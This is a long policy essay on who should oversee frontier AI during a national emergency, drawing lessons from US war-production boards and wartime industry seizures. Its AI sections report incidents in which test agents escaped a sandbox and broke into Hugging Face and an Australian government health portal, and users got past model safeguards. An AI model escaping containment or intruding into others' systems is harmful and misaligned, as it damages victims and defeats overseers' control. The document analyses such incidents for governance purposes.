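# Governing frontier AI during a national emergency: who should run oversight and what role industry staff should play

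## What counts as an AI emergency, and what must be overseen?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Current systems write software, do research and operate computers for long stretches with little human help. They are trained by a small number of companies, usually called frontier developers or laboratories. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. France has Mistral, and China has several. Some lawmakers have defined the group by revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a developer to shut a model down, covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

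Emergency oversight of frontier AI is the public authority to find out what these systems are doing, and to halt or redirect them, when harm is coming too fast for ordinary regulation. In many emergencies, such as floods, a government can send its own experts, but most of the people who understand a frontier model, and nearly all of those who can log in and turn it off, work for the company that built it. A government therefore has to decide what official role to give them.

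### Three kinds of emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which AI causes or threatens severe harm faster than ordinary government procedure can respond. AI can be the source of the harm, a resource the state wants in some other crisis, or something an enemy steals or sabotages.

When AI causes an emergency, the harm may come from a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The harm may also come from people who use AI to attack others, for instance by disabling a power grid or making a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as emergencies, but only when the damage is at least on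 the scale of a major natural disaster.

Governments are probably better prepared for AI-enabled attacks than for losing control of an AI model. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) assessed what a government would need to do in a range of AI crises and whether it could do so without special preparation. In their ratings, existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less able to handle loss of control. The evidence is limited, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible. Health and cyber defence agencies already exist, and either could take charge of an attack in its own field while the developer supplied information about the model. No agency is as clearly responsible for an escaped model.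 The developer would hold most of the evidence and controls, and its own mistake might have caused the escape.

In an emergency, the state may want AI as a resource even if nothing has gone wrong with the model. A government at war might want priority access to a company's systems for intelligence work, cyber operations or planning. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reported that President Trump already describes AI as a race with China in which "whoever wins AI, wins". Fortune (2026) noted that no clear rules set out which safeguards governments themselves need when they give AI agents access to military and intelligence systems. A defence department that urgently wants a system is a poor judge of whether it is safe to use, so the overseer needs to be as independent of the department as of the company.

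Theft mostly concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes the theft of weights by a foreign actor among its three scenarios for the US government. This looks like work for counter-intelligence officers. The company is the victim, but a member of its staff may be the thief, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. After a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023, its executives told staff and the board, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). They kept the details from the public because the hacker had not reached the data of users or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign government and judged that the breach posed no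 risk to national security. They may well have been right, but a private company was making a national security judgement about its own breach.

### Emergencies with and without a declaration

A declared national emergency is a formal act that activates powers Congress has attached to it. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency and demands immediate action from Congress. His speech changed no law. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed, and Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, had not moved since it went to committee in September.

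The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the speech had no legal effect but could still do damage. It mainly argued that if politicians call the present state of AI an emergency, the public may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also urged people to discuss in advance how to limit government power if a president declared an AI emergency.

This objection is partly right. Sanders's case, as recounted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), grouped the escape of AI from human control with recent disruptions to banking and air travel, lost jobs, privacy and the welfare of children. Job losses that build up over years are serious, but Congress has time to legislate about them. It may not have that time if a model escapes. Cato's examples of past false alarms, the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 language model GPT-2,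 are less persuasive after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

A severe AI emergency could also occur without being declared. Only the president can make the declaration. According to the Los Angeles Times, he has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", while also claiming that his administration already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. An arrangement that takes effect only after a presidential declaration therefore depends on the president agreeing that there is an emergency.

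### Five tasks and three roles

Emergency oversight consists of several jobs that different people can do, so "Who should be in charge?" is too coarse a question. The jobs are detecting the problem, declaring it an emergency (formally or not) so that faster procedures apply, ordering a response, carrying out that response, and reviewing what happened afterwards.

Mengesha and colleagues give a reason to plan around jobs like these rather than around one predicted disaster. A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Nobody can predict which AI crisis will come, but a government can imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented servers and ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible and what legal power could be used to stop it.

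Industry staff, meaning the executives, engineers and safety researchers of frontier developers, could take part in any of the five tasks as advisers, operators or supervisors. Advisers give information and opinions, operators carry out orders on the systems, and supervisors decide what companies must do.

| Task | Industry staff as advisers | As operators | As supervisors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
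| Detecting | Explain odd activity to officials | Run the monitoring tools | Decide which warnings must go to the government |
| Declaring | Estimate how bad things could get | Collect the evidence | Decide that emergency procedures begin |
| Ordering | Set out the options and what each would break | Confirm that an order is feasible | Choose the order and issue it, perhaps to a rival company |
| Carrying out | Guide a government team | Shut down or restrict the system | Judge whether a company has complied |
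| Reviewing | Answer investigators' questions | Preserve and hand over records | Decide who was at fault and what must change |

Suppose a developer finds that a model that schedules operations for hospitals in four countries is also copying itself onto outside servers. The engineer on the night shift knows which machines run the model and what will stop working if they are shut down. A minister acting without her might shut down the wrong ones. So she has to carry out the shutdown, and somebody should ask her opinion first. But the decision requires weighing the danger to hospital patients against a danger to everyone else, and she has no mandate to do that. She has not seen the intelligence reports. Her employer could lose customers, she may own its shares, and the public cannot remove her if she gets it wrong.

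Engineers could still stop some things on their own authority. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares this to a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the countdown without winning an argument first, and distinguishes the power to stop from a right to recommend stopping. Giving engineers that power seems right for a company's own tests, where a needless pause wastes some time and money, but cutting off a service that other people rely on is a bigger decision. Companies currently decide much of this themselves. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares laws and company policies by who may halt an AI system, lists no binding halting provision in Google DeepMind's safety framework or in the commitments that developers made at Seoul in 2024.

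The US government tried a version of this division of labour in June 2026. Officials had learned, reportedly from Amazon, that users could get around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls that the problem was smaller than they thought, but he did not convince them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic carried out the order after advising against it. The order was blunt, because Anthropic effectively had to disable the models for every customer in the world to comply (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*).

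### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The question became much more practical a month later, when some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with certain safeguards deliberately off. The models were running as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, and they got out of the test environment. About 700 agents took part, according to an analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

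Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and reported that the company had told law enforcement and that nobody yet knew whose model it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, its staff found the link to their own agents on 20 July, and the company disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

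In that announcement OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover it, but about a week after the victim had dealt with the attack, and after earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents in testing, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the table's terms, operators had made a supervisor's decision, probably without thinking of it as one.

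It is less clear what the government knew and when. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios received a briefing on the disclosure and that Senator Mark Warner talked to OpenAI employees after the announcement. Two days after the disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

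California's frontier AI law did not require the hack to be reported. A state emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not passed any law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate.

The attack on Hugging Face was plainly not an AI emergency by the standard of a major natural disaster. The agents reached internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face contained them. It came close by the standard of speed, because it was over before any official could have given a useful order. It also showed that the three kinds of emergency can be hard for the victim to tell apart. For several days Hugging Face could not have told investigators whether the attack came from a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory's runaway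 test. A government that assigns a different overseer to each kind therefore still needs someone to take the initial report.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September Australia revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI found this out on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days, by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

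### Four tests for an overseer

Any proposal for who should carry out these tasks has to do reasonably well on competence, speed, conflicts of interest and accountability. These criteria conflict. For example, a company's own engineers can usually act soonest, but they also have the most at stake and the least duty to the public.

Competence means understanding a system well enough to give the right order and to foresee what that order will break. Industry staff have the advantage here, though a smaller one than it might seem. Four sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several model tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times). OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Outsiders can be held back by the models' safety filters, which blocked Hugging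 Face when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. A government team without prior access could hit the same obstacle.

Speed here means the total time from the first warning to the completed shutdown. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. In the July episode, OpenAI made its public statement 10 days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so even after a prompt report, officials could still lose time arguing about whether the incident qualifies.

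A conflict of interest exists when a private stake could affect a public decision, whether or not it does. In July OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It still disclosed the link to its agents a day after finding it, which counts in its favour. But an official taking advice from its staff that week would have been relying on people with a great deal to lose. Officials also have stakes of their own, such as wanting to stay ahead of China.

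Accountability means that the public can find out who made a decision and do something about it. *Who Can Say No?* asks for the name of the person or body responsible for choosing to go ahead despite a warning. After the July incident, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI also set the scope and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and a state investigator with that power does not have to accept the company's choice of dates.

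## What happened when business executives ran war production?

In both world wars, the US government had to direct industries that its officials barely understood, and it filled the agencies in charge with executives from those industries. Some only gave advice, but many supervised companies, sometimes including their own employers.

### Industry committees in the First World War

Congress created the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries, in 1916 to plan how industry would supply a war. Its advisory commission, whose members were mostly businessmen, did much of the work. Daniel Willard, president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, handled the railways. Julius Rosenwald of Sears, Roebuck handled supplies, and the Wall Street financier Bernard Baruch handled raw materials.

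The executives organized quickly. According to Time's *All Out*, Baruch had committees of industry leaders for leather, rubber, steel, wool, nickel, oil, zinc, coal and spruce in place two weeks before the United States entered the war in April 1917. At that point War Department officers did not have even hypothetical plans for equipping an army of any size.

The problem was that the same people acted as both buyer and seller. The commission told businessmen to form committees that would both sell their products to the government and fix the prices, according to the Mises Institute's *War Collectivism in World War I*, a chapter by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. A steelmaker could therefore help decide how much steel the government needed and what it should pay, and then fill the order.

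Congress responded on 10 August 1917 with the Lever Act (U.S. Congress, 1917). Most of the Act concerns food and fuel, but section 3 applied to government purchases of every kind and to anyone acting for the United States, paid or unpaid, "including an advisory capacity". It treated advising on a contract differently from awarding it. A man with a financial interest in a contract could recommend it to a government board, or sit on a committee that did, if he first disclosed the interest fully in writing. He could not take part in awarding the contract or press the officer who signed contracts to place it. A wilful violation could bring a $10,000 fine, five years in prison, or both.

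This was a sensible rule, and it let the government keep hearing from people who knew the business. But it applied only to contracts. An executive might also help his company a great deal by delaying an order that would hurt his industry, or by cutting a competitor's supply of copper. A similar rule for AI would not cover an order to shut down a rival's model.

Four months later the Council dissolved its industry committees. In a statement in the government's daily bulletin (Committee on Public Information, *Council of National Defense Issues Statement Explaining New Plan of Organization*, 1917), the Council warmly thanked the members and called their position "embarrassing" because they seemed to be acting for both the government and their industries. From then on the government would hire qualified individuals as its own employees and expert advisers, and the industries would choose their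 own committees to represent them. The Council did not mention the Lever Act, but the new plan made it much easier to tell whom each man worked for.

### The War Industries Board

The War Industries Board, which President Wilson had set up within the Council in July 1917, put this plan into practice. Wilson made Baruch its chairman in March 1918. The board had about 60 commodity sections, government bodies that supervised particular goods, such as steel or chemicals. Industries appointed more than 300 war service committees through the US Chamber of Commerce to deal with these sections. A committee could tell a section what its industry was able to produce, and the section would decide what the country needed from it.

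In practice, little separated the War Industries Board's sections from the industry committees. Businessmen from the industry concerned ran almost every section. J. Leonard Replogle, a former president of American Vanadium, headed the steel section. The government set broad steel policy and left Elbert Gary, the head of US Steel, to carry it out with a committee of the largest producers. The historian Paul Koistinen, in an extract on Perlego's *War Industries Board* page, concludes that the sections and committees "usually operated as one".

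Baruch was more careful than the system required. He sold his market holdings when he joined the board and put $5 million into government bonds, and his taxable income fell from $2.3 million before the war to $617,000 in 1917, according to Time's *U.S. At War* (1943). Selling his holdings set a good precedent, but one that few people can afford to follow.

The board could cut off materials to a manufacturer who refused to cooperate. But even with that power and its inside knowledge of industry, it did not have the upper hand over big industries such as steel and motor vehicles, and Baruch had to bargain with them. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, dismisses as legend the idea that he was an economic dictator.

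The conflict of interest probably cost the public most through prices. The price-fixing committee set each price high enough to give the least efficient producers a fair profit, so the efficient ones, which were mostly large, made unusually high profits. Its chairman, Robert Brookings, told the nickel industry that the committee did not envy its profits and was "more in the attitude of justifying them if we can". Grosvenor Clarkson, a leading member of the board who wrote its history, admitted that the system invigorated big business and was hard on small firms.

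Rothbard regards all this as a cartel with government backing. Koistinen calls the board crude but effective, and thinks its greatest obstacle was the War Department, which resisted coordinating its purchases with anyone until the procurement system began to break down in the winter of 1917–18. These judgements are more compatible than they look, because a price high enough to keep the highest-cost mill running produces more steel quickly but also overpays the more efficient mills.

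The board closed soon after the armistice, and the businessmen went home. The federal government kept very little of the expertise it had borrowed for 18 months. Robert Lewis, in another history excerpted on the Perlego page, finds that by the end of the war the government still knew little about the country's industrial capacity beyond a basic inventory of factories and their locations.

Britain had centralised munitions supply much earlier, in 1915, under a Ministry of Munitions led by David Lloyd George. He also recruited businessmen, wanting men of "push and go", but they worked inside a government department under a minister who answered to Parliament. The ministry could limit profits at private munitions works and run its own factories. Some American politicians wanted to copy it, but according to 1914-1918-online, centralisation on that scale would have gone against American political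 and economic habits. A ministry did not remove the problem either. Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* reported that in March 1942 the Economist complained about businessmen in British government posts, saying that a man who had spent his life in a trade would see the pain of a necessary measure "more clearly than the necessity".

### Dollar-a-year men in the Second World War

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, it recruited executives again. The Office of Production Management, under William Knudsen of General Motors, ran industrial mobilisation during 1941. In January 1942 President Roosevelt replaced it with the War Production Board and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, in charge.

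Both agencies relied on dollar-a-year men, business executives who served for a token government salary. Hundreds served, and their companies usually kept paying them. Time described them as "still drawing industry's thousands".

Executives at the War Production Board could rarely award contracts to their own companies. The board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Treasury did the buying. The board divided scarce materials between competing uses, supervised the production of materials and components, and decided how much civilian industry could keep producing. These decisions could be worth more to a company than any one contract. A firm that had to stop making refrigerators in February, while a competitor continued until June, might permanently lose its dealers and customers.

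Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, held one of the most important of these posts, chief of the board's Bureau of Industry Branches. He explained the procedure for converting factories to war work when officials met the trade press on 13 February 1942, according to the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). General Electric made both household appliances and military equipment. This does not show that Reed favoured his company, but the company would have had a stake in almost any decision he made about conversion.

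The board had some internal checks. By its own account, staff reviewed proposed orders for consistency with the public interest before issuing them, companies could appeal for exemptions, and labour had advisory committees, as industry did. The board also included people without company ties, and at least some of the ambition behind American war production came from one of them. Nelson chose Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old government economist, for his planning committee. According to Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys*, Nathan had pressed for all-out expansion from the early days of defence work and had helped to get the "Victory Program" adopted.

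That check did not last. Early in 1943 a reorganisation put the planning committee under the board's executive vice chairman, Charles E. Wilson, who had also come from General Electric. The committee's members resigned in the spring and Wilson abolished it in June, according to the introduction to its minutes (War Production Board).

### The Truman Committee

The more important check came from the Senate, which set up a special committee in March 1941 to investigate the defence programme. Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, had requested the committee and became its first chairman. It had seven members from both parties and a budget of $15,000.

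Truman asked the public to write in, and thousands did. The committee's staff often used the letters as leads, and the senators also inspected sites themselves. They began with nine army camps and found that overspending was normal. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, the government was paying for 17 miles of railway to bring in building supplies, but the builders could not finish the line until the camp was already built. The army changed how it awarded contracts after the committee reported, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

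One letter accused Wright Aeronautical, an aircraft engine maker, of falsifying inspection records. The committee heard that managers had deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts so they could ship the parts. An army inspector said that when he complained about rough bearings, he was told not to be choosy in wartime. Some army officials regarded such letters as insubordination. The War Department eventually sued the company.

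Over seven years, the Truman Committee held 432 public hearings and about 300 closed ones, called nearly 1,800 witnesses and issued 51 reports, all unanimous, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*. The Levin Center also repeats an estimate that the committee saved $10–15 billion at a cost of less than $1 million. The savings figure is less reliable than the count of hearings because it depends heavily on guesses about waste that never happened, but even a small fraction of it would have justified the cost many times over.

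The committee tended to avoid controversial subjects, including charges from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated in hiring. But it could call witnesses whom neither the companies nor the board had chosen, and it could examine any month without permission. After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to close it down. It survived, and its attacks on waste helped persuade Roosevelt to replace the Office of Production Management.

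### Truman against Nelson, January 1942

The committee objected to dollar-a-year men partly because the companies that lent them gained benefits that it described in its January 1942 report as "less tangible" than contracts but perhaps more important. A socialist article kept by the Marxists Internet Archive (1942) quotes this passage and summarises the committee's findings on metals. Copper, lead and zinc companies had held back increases in output to get better prices, and the government had then agreed to pay 42% more for copper and 33% more for zinc on production above the 1941 level. The article is openly hostile to business, and paying more for extra output can be a reasonable way to open up expensive mines, but if the companies had waited for prices to rise, the government rewarded them for it.

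Nelson answered the senators in person on 28 January. He said that he had to have dollar-a-year men because they knew business, and that the committee was hampering him by frightening away people he badly needed, according to a press caption in the Truman Library's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942). He had been in the job for about two weeks, and the country had been at war for seven. The government had no reserve of civil servants who knew how to convert a typewriter factory to make guns.

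The committee kept criticising Nelson's policy, but the executives stayed and were still running much of the board that spring.

Nelson showed that the government needed people from industry, which almost nobody denied, but not that their companies had to keep paying them. The government could have asked each man to resign from his company and take a public salary, at the risk that some would refuse. Whether the board would have lost its best people that way depended on those executives' circumstances, including their mortgages, and not on whether their knowledge was essential. Defending any conflict of interest by pointing to expertise has the same problem, because needing the experts does not show that the conflict is necessary.

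### Conversion and the Guthrie affair

Roosevelt wanted 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 anti-aircraft guns in 1942. According to Victory (1942), the government's war production bulletin, Nelson presented a study in February which found that the country could reach these targets only if many plants switched from peacetime goods to weapons, and he devoted the next six months to that switch.

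Conversion to war production had been slow. The Office of Production Management had ordered car makers to limit output in January 1942, the first full month after Pearl Harbor, to no more than 49% of the previous January's level. Around the same time, one of the Office's officials told a House committee that converting 15 durable goods industries even halfway might add $3.9 billion worth of weapons a year. The US produced about $8.5 billion worth of military equipment in all of 1941, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

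The industry's explanation was technical. In 1941 people contended that car plants could not make war materials. *First Rough Draft of Outline of Possible Report*, an undated Truman Committee draft, calls this baseless. The car companies knew the most about what their machines could do, but they also had the strongest reason to prefer that answer, so a senator in 1941 would have had trouble telling whether he was hearing an engineering judgement or a commercial one. An official who asks a frontier developer whether a model can safely be switched off at short notice will be in much the same position.

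In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, the head of the War Production Board's textile division, and some of his assistants resigned in protest. Guthrie said that the dollar-a-year men were generally holding back all-out conversion. *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production* (Roland, 1942), an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, describes him as a former sewing machine monopolist. That label is partisan, but if he did come from industry, then a business background did not by itself make an official protect industry.

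Both houses of Congress looked into his charges. A House military affairs committee issued a short interim report, May's *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, interim report* (1942). In part 8 of *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (1942), Truman's committee focused mostly on conversion in the consumer goods industries.

In June the Truman Committee largely agreed with Guthrie. It suggested that the executives' loyalties had delayed maximum war production, and concluded that the executives were "unable to divorce themselves from their subconscious gravitation to their own industries", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

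The word "subconscious" is important because the committee was describing men who probably thought they were doing their duty while repeatedly giving the benefit of the doubt to the industry they knew. Section 3 of the Lever Act would have done little about this, because everyone already knew where these men came from, so they had no secret interest to disclose, and often there was no contract. Requiring each man to stand aside from decisions about his own company would have helped only a little more, because their bias was towards the whole industry.

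Guthrie resigned in March and the committee reported in June, which was fast for a congressional inquiry. But by then the main decisions about conversion had been made.

### Weighing the record

The United States produced a vast quantity of weapons. Output of military equipment rose from about $8.5 billion in 1941 to $60 billion in 1944 at constant prices, according to EBSCO. War production rose from 2% of the country's total output in 1939 to 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943, a figure that *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* quotes. American factories built 96,359 aircraft in 1944. When Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 in 1940, many people thought it unrealistic. The board's 1944 report estimated that the country produced more than one and a half times as many combat munitions that year as the Axis powers. Even the Truman Committee called the national effort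 magnificent in a later annual report.

But the board was not a great success as an organisation. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the effort, argues that it was inefficient and that output could have been higher. It notes that the government set up its first mobilisation agency in August 1939 and did not settle on a final arrangement until May 1943. Some of that delay had nothing to do with executives, since the country was neutral for more than two of those years and much of Congress wanted it to stay neutral.

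By early 1943, disputes that no single agency could settle were piling up, according to *Coordinating the War Agencies*, an official history. Roosevelt had already turned to James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, whose office replaced the War Production Board as the final arbiter of the economy. EBSCO credits Byrnes's political astuteness for his success in sorting out the priorities problem. This is fairly good evidence that the hard part of the supervisor's job was choosing among the demands of the army, the navy, the Allies and civilians, and that knowing how to run a factory did not help much with that.

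Industry knowledge was not always reliable at lower levels, either. In 1941 the country discovered that it was badly short of aluminium. According to Time's *Who Fumbled Aluminum*, the Truman Committee wanted to know why the army, navy, defence agencies and aluminium industry had all failed to foresee the shortage the previous autumn. The committee also found that Alcoa, the dominant producer, and Standard Oil had deliberately slowed the development of substitutes or created artificial shortages of materials they controlled. Either the industry's experts made the same honest mistake as everyone else, or their forecast was dishonest and the government should not have relied on it.

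About two-thirds of the value of prime contracts from June 1940 to September 1944 went to 100 companies, according to *Economic Concentration and World War II* (1946), a report by the Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency set up to help small manufacturers. This is weak evidence that the dollar-a-year men favored large firms, because the armed services signed most of the contracts and wanted bombers and battleships, which small workshops cannot build. Prime contractors also passed part of the work on to smaller firms. Truman's biographer Alonzo Hamby, quoted by the U.S. Senate Historical Office, thinks that spreading the work among tens of thousands of small enterprises "was never feasible".

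Historians still disagree about how much credit the executives deserve. Arthur Herman, in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), gives businessmen such as Knudsen much of it, because they knew how to organise mass production and persuaded their peers to take it on. Bruce Catton, who had worked for the War Production Board, blamed the dollar-a-year men in *The War Lords of Washington* (1948) for protecting business as usual while the country armed. Each has a good case about a different stage. The executives look worst in 1941 and early 1942, when they were acting as supervisors and somebody had to order companies to give up profitable civilian work. They look best after those orders were in place, when they were acting much more as operators and the problem was building more aircraft.

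None of this shows what would have happened without the executives. The United States had no similar board staffed by civil servants to compare with theirs, and Britain, the obvious comparison, also recruited businessmen. The country also had about 5 million people out of work at the end of 1941, along with idle factories and almost unlimited public money, so any competent board would have overseen a huge rise in output. While the executives ran the board, Truman's committee read letters from their critics and called the executives to testify. The record doesn't show how much of what they achieved depended on that scrutiny, so it doesn't support bringing in executives without such a committee.

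## When governments seized industries, who ran them?

Instead of putting executives in charge of an industry, a government can take over its companies. In a seizure, the government takes possession of a private business and later returns it to its owners, while nationalisation transfers ownership to the government. The US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to Lawfare. In the railways, coal and steel, officials lacked the knowledge to run the businesses they had taken over and mostly relied on the existing managers.

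### The railways, 1917 to 1920

When the United States entered the First World War, the railways first tried to coordinate traffic voluntarily, through a board of five railway presidents and chairmen. The Princeton economist Frank Dixon judged in *Railroads and Government* (1922) that the board never fully succeeded. The companies were already struggling by the end of 1916, when they were short of more than 114,000 freight cars, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2024). Freight traffic had grown by 32% that year but revenue by only 17%, partly because regulators had not approved rate increases, and the board could not change that.

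President Wilson took over the railways on 26 December 1917, using a wartime power that Congress had granted in 1916 (National Constitution Center, *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*). He put his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, William McAdoo, in charge of a new Railroad Administration. At the time, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, according to McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918).

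The railways employed about 1.7 million people, and McAdoo had no federal staff who could direct them. According to the reference entry *Railroad Administration, U.S.*, each railway therefore generally kept its own personnel under a federal manager, usually an officer of the same company. Regional directors, all experienced railway executives, supervised these managers and had wide discretion, which allowed McAdoo to keep his Washington office small.

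McAdoo did require regional directors, federal managers and general managers to give up any position as an officer or director of a railway company, writing that "no man can serve two masters". The officers who stayed with the companies looked after the shareholders' interests and had no say in running the trains.

McAdoo required railway officers to leave their companies if they took government posts, which Donald Nelson did not ask of his dollar-a-year men in 1942. McAdoo's requirement worked reasonably well. The government paid the regional directors $40,000 to $50,000 a year, while railway companies had paid as much as $100,000. Some officers chose to stay with their companies, but many moved, and McAdoo filled the posts.

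Resigning did not make an executive neutral, though. Alfred Smith, the first director of the eastern region, was president of the New York Central, and his region included its great rival, the Pennsylvania Railroad. He held both jobs for several months. McAdoo and Smith sent western traffic over the New York Central instead of the Pennsylvania, whose officers deeply resented taking orders from a competitor. The new routes made sense because the Pennsylvania's lines ran through Pittsburgh, where congestion had caused some of the worst blockages in the country. Smith may well have been right, but the Pennsylvania had little reason to trust his decision. He gave up the New York Central presidency in May 1918 and returned to it in June 1919. A later reorganisation put the Pennsylvania's lines east of the Ohio River in a separate district under a different director.

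The owners got fairly generous terms. The government promised each company a yearly payment based on its average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, according to Financial History. The *Railway Administration Act* (1918) also required every agreement to provide for repairs and renewals, and set a deadline of 21 months after a peace treaty for returning the railways to private control. But in September 1918, after eight months of federal control, McAdoo and the companies were still only approaching a contract. By then, the government had advanced the companies about $204 million.

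Service improved during 1918. McAdoo reported that the railways carried 8.9% more freight in April than a year earlier, that the average carload was 14.4% heavier, and that the backlog in the east had cleared by September. Some improvements came from changes that competing companies would have had little reason to make. For example, Baltimore and Ohio trains from Washington began using the Pennsylvania's station in New York, so their passengers no longer had to finish the journey by ferry. McAdoo was assessing his own work, and the end of an unusually severe winter must have helped. He admitted that he could not yet connect the results to particular reforms.

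McAdoo raised wages and then raised freight rates by an average of 25%, assuming that the two would roughly balance. But expenses exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over 26 months, and guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after the government returned the lines cost another $536 million, according to Time.

Dixon considered the first year a success on the whole, but the second unsatisfactory because everyone was waiting to see what would happen next. The deficit is weak evidence that officials managed the railways badly, because operating expenses rose from about 85% of revenue in 1919 to 94% in 1920, even though the companies got the railways back on 1 March 1920, according to the *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921).

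### Coal mines and a mail-order company

In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labour secretary, recalled officials discussing whether the government could take over coal mines. The Bureau of Mines estimated coal reserves and wrote safety codes, but she said its officials "didn't know how to run a mine at all". She thought taking over without preparation would be absurdly dangerous.

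The government still seized the mines several times to stop strikes. In May 1943 Roosevelt told his interior secretary to take over mines where miners had stopped work or were threatening to. Mine officials had to agree to act as agents for the government, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!"

More seizures followed in November 1943, April 1945 and May 1946. Each time the interior secretary appointed the president of each mining company as "operating manager for the United States". The United States Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* reports that the government required one Tennessee mine to fly the flag, post a notice and give the miners some extra benefits. Otherwise it generally left the company's president to run the business as he saw fit.

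The government did take over the decision that had caused the strike. It seized nearly all the country's soft-coal mines on 21 May 1946, and eight days later the interior secretary signed an agreement with John L. Lewis, the head of the miners' union, according to the Department of Justice (1947). The mine owners did not sign it. Managers still decided how to dig coal, but they no longer controlled the miners' pay.

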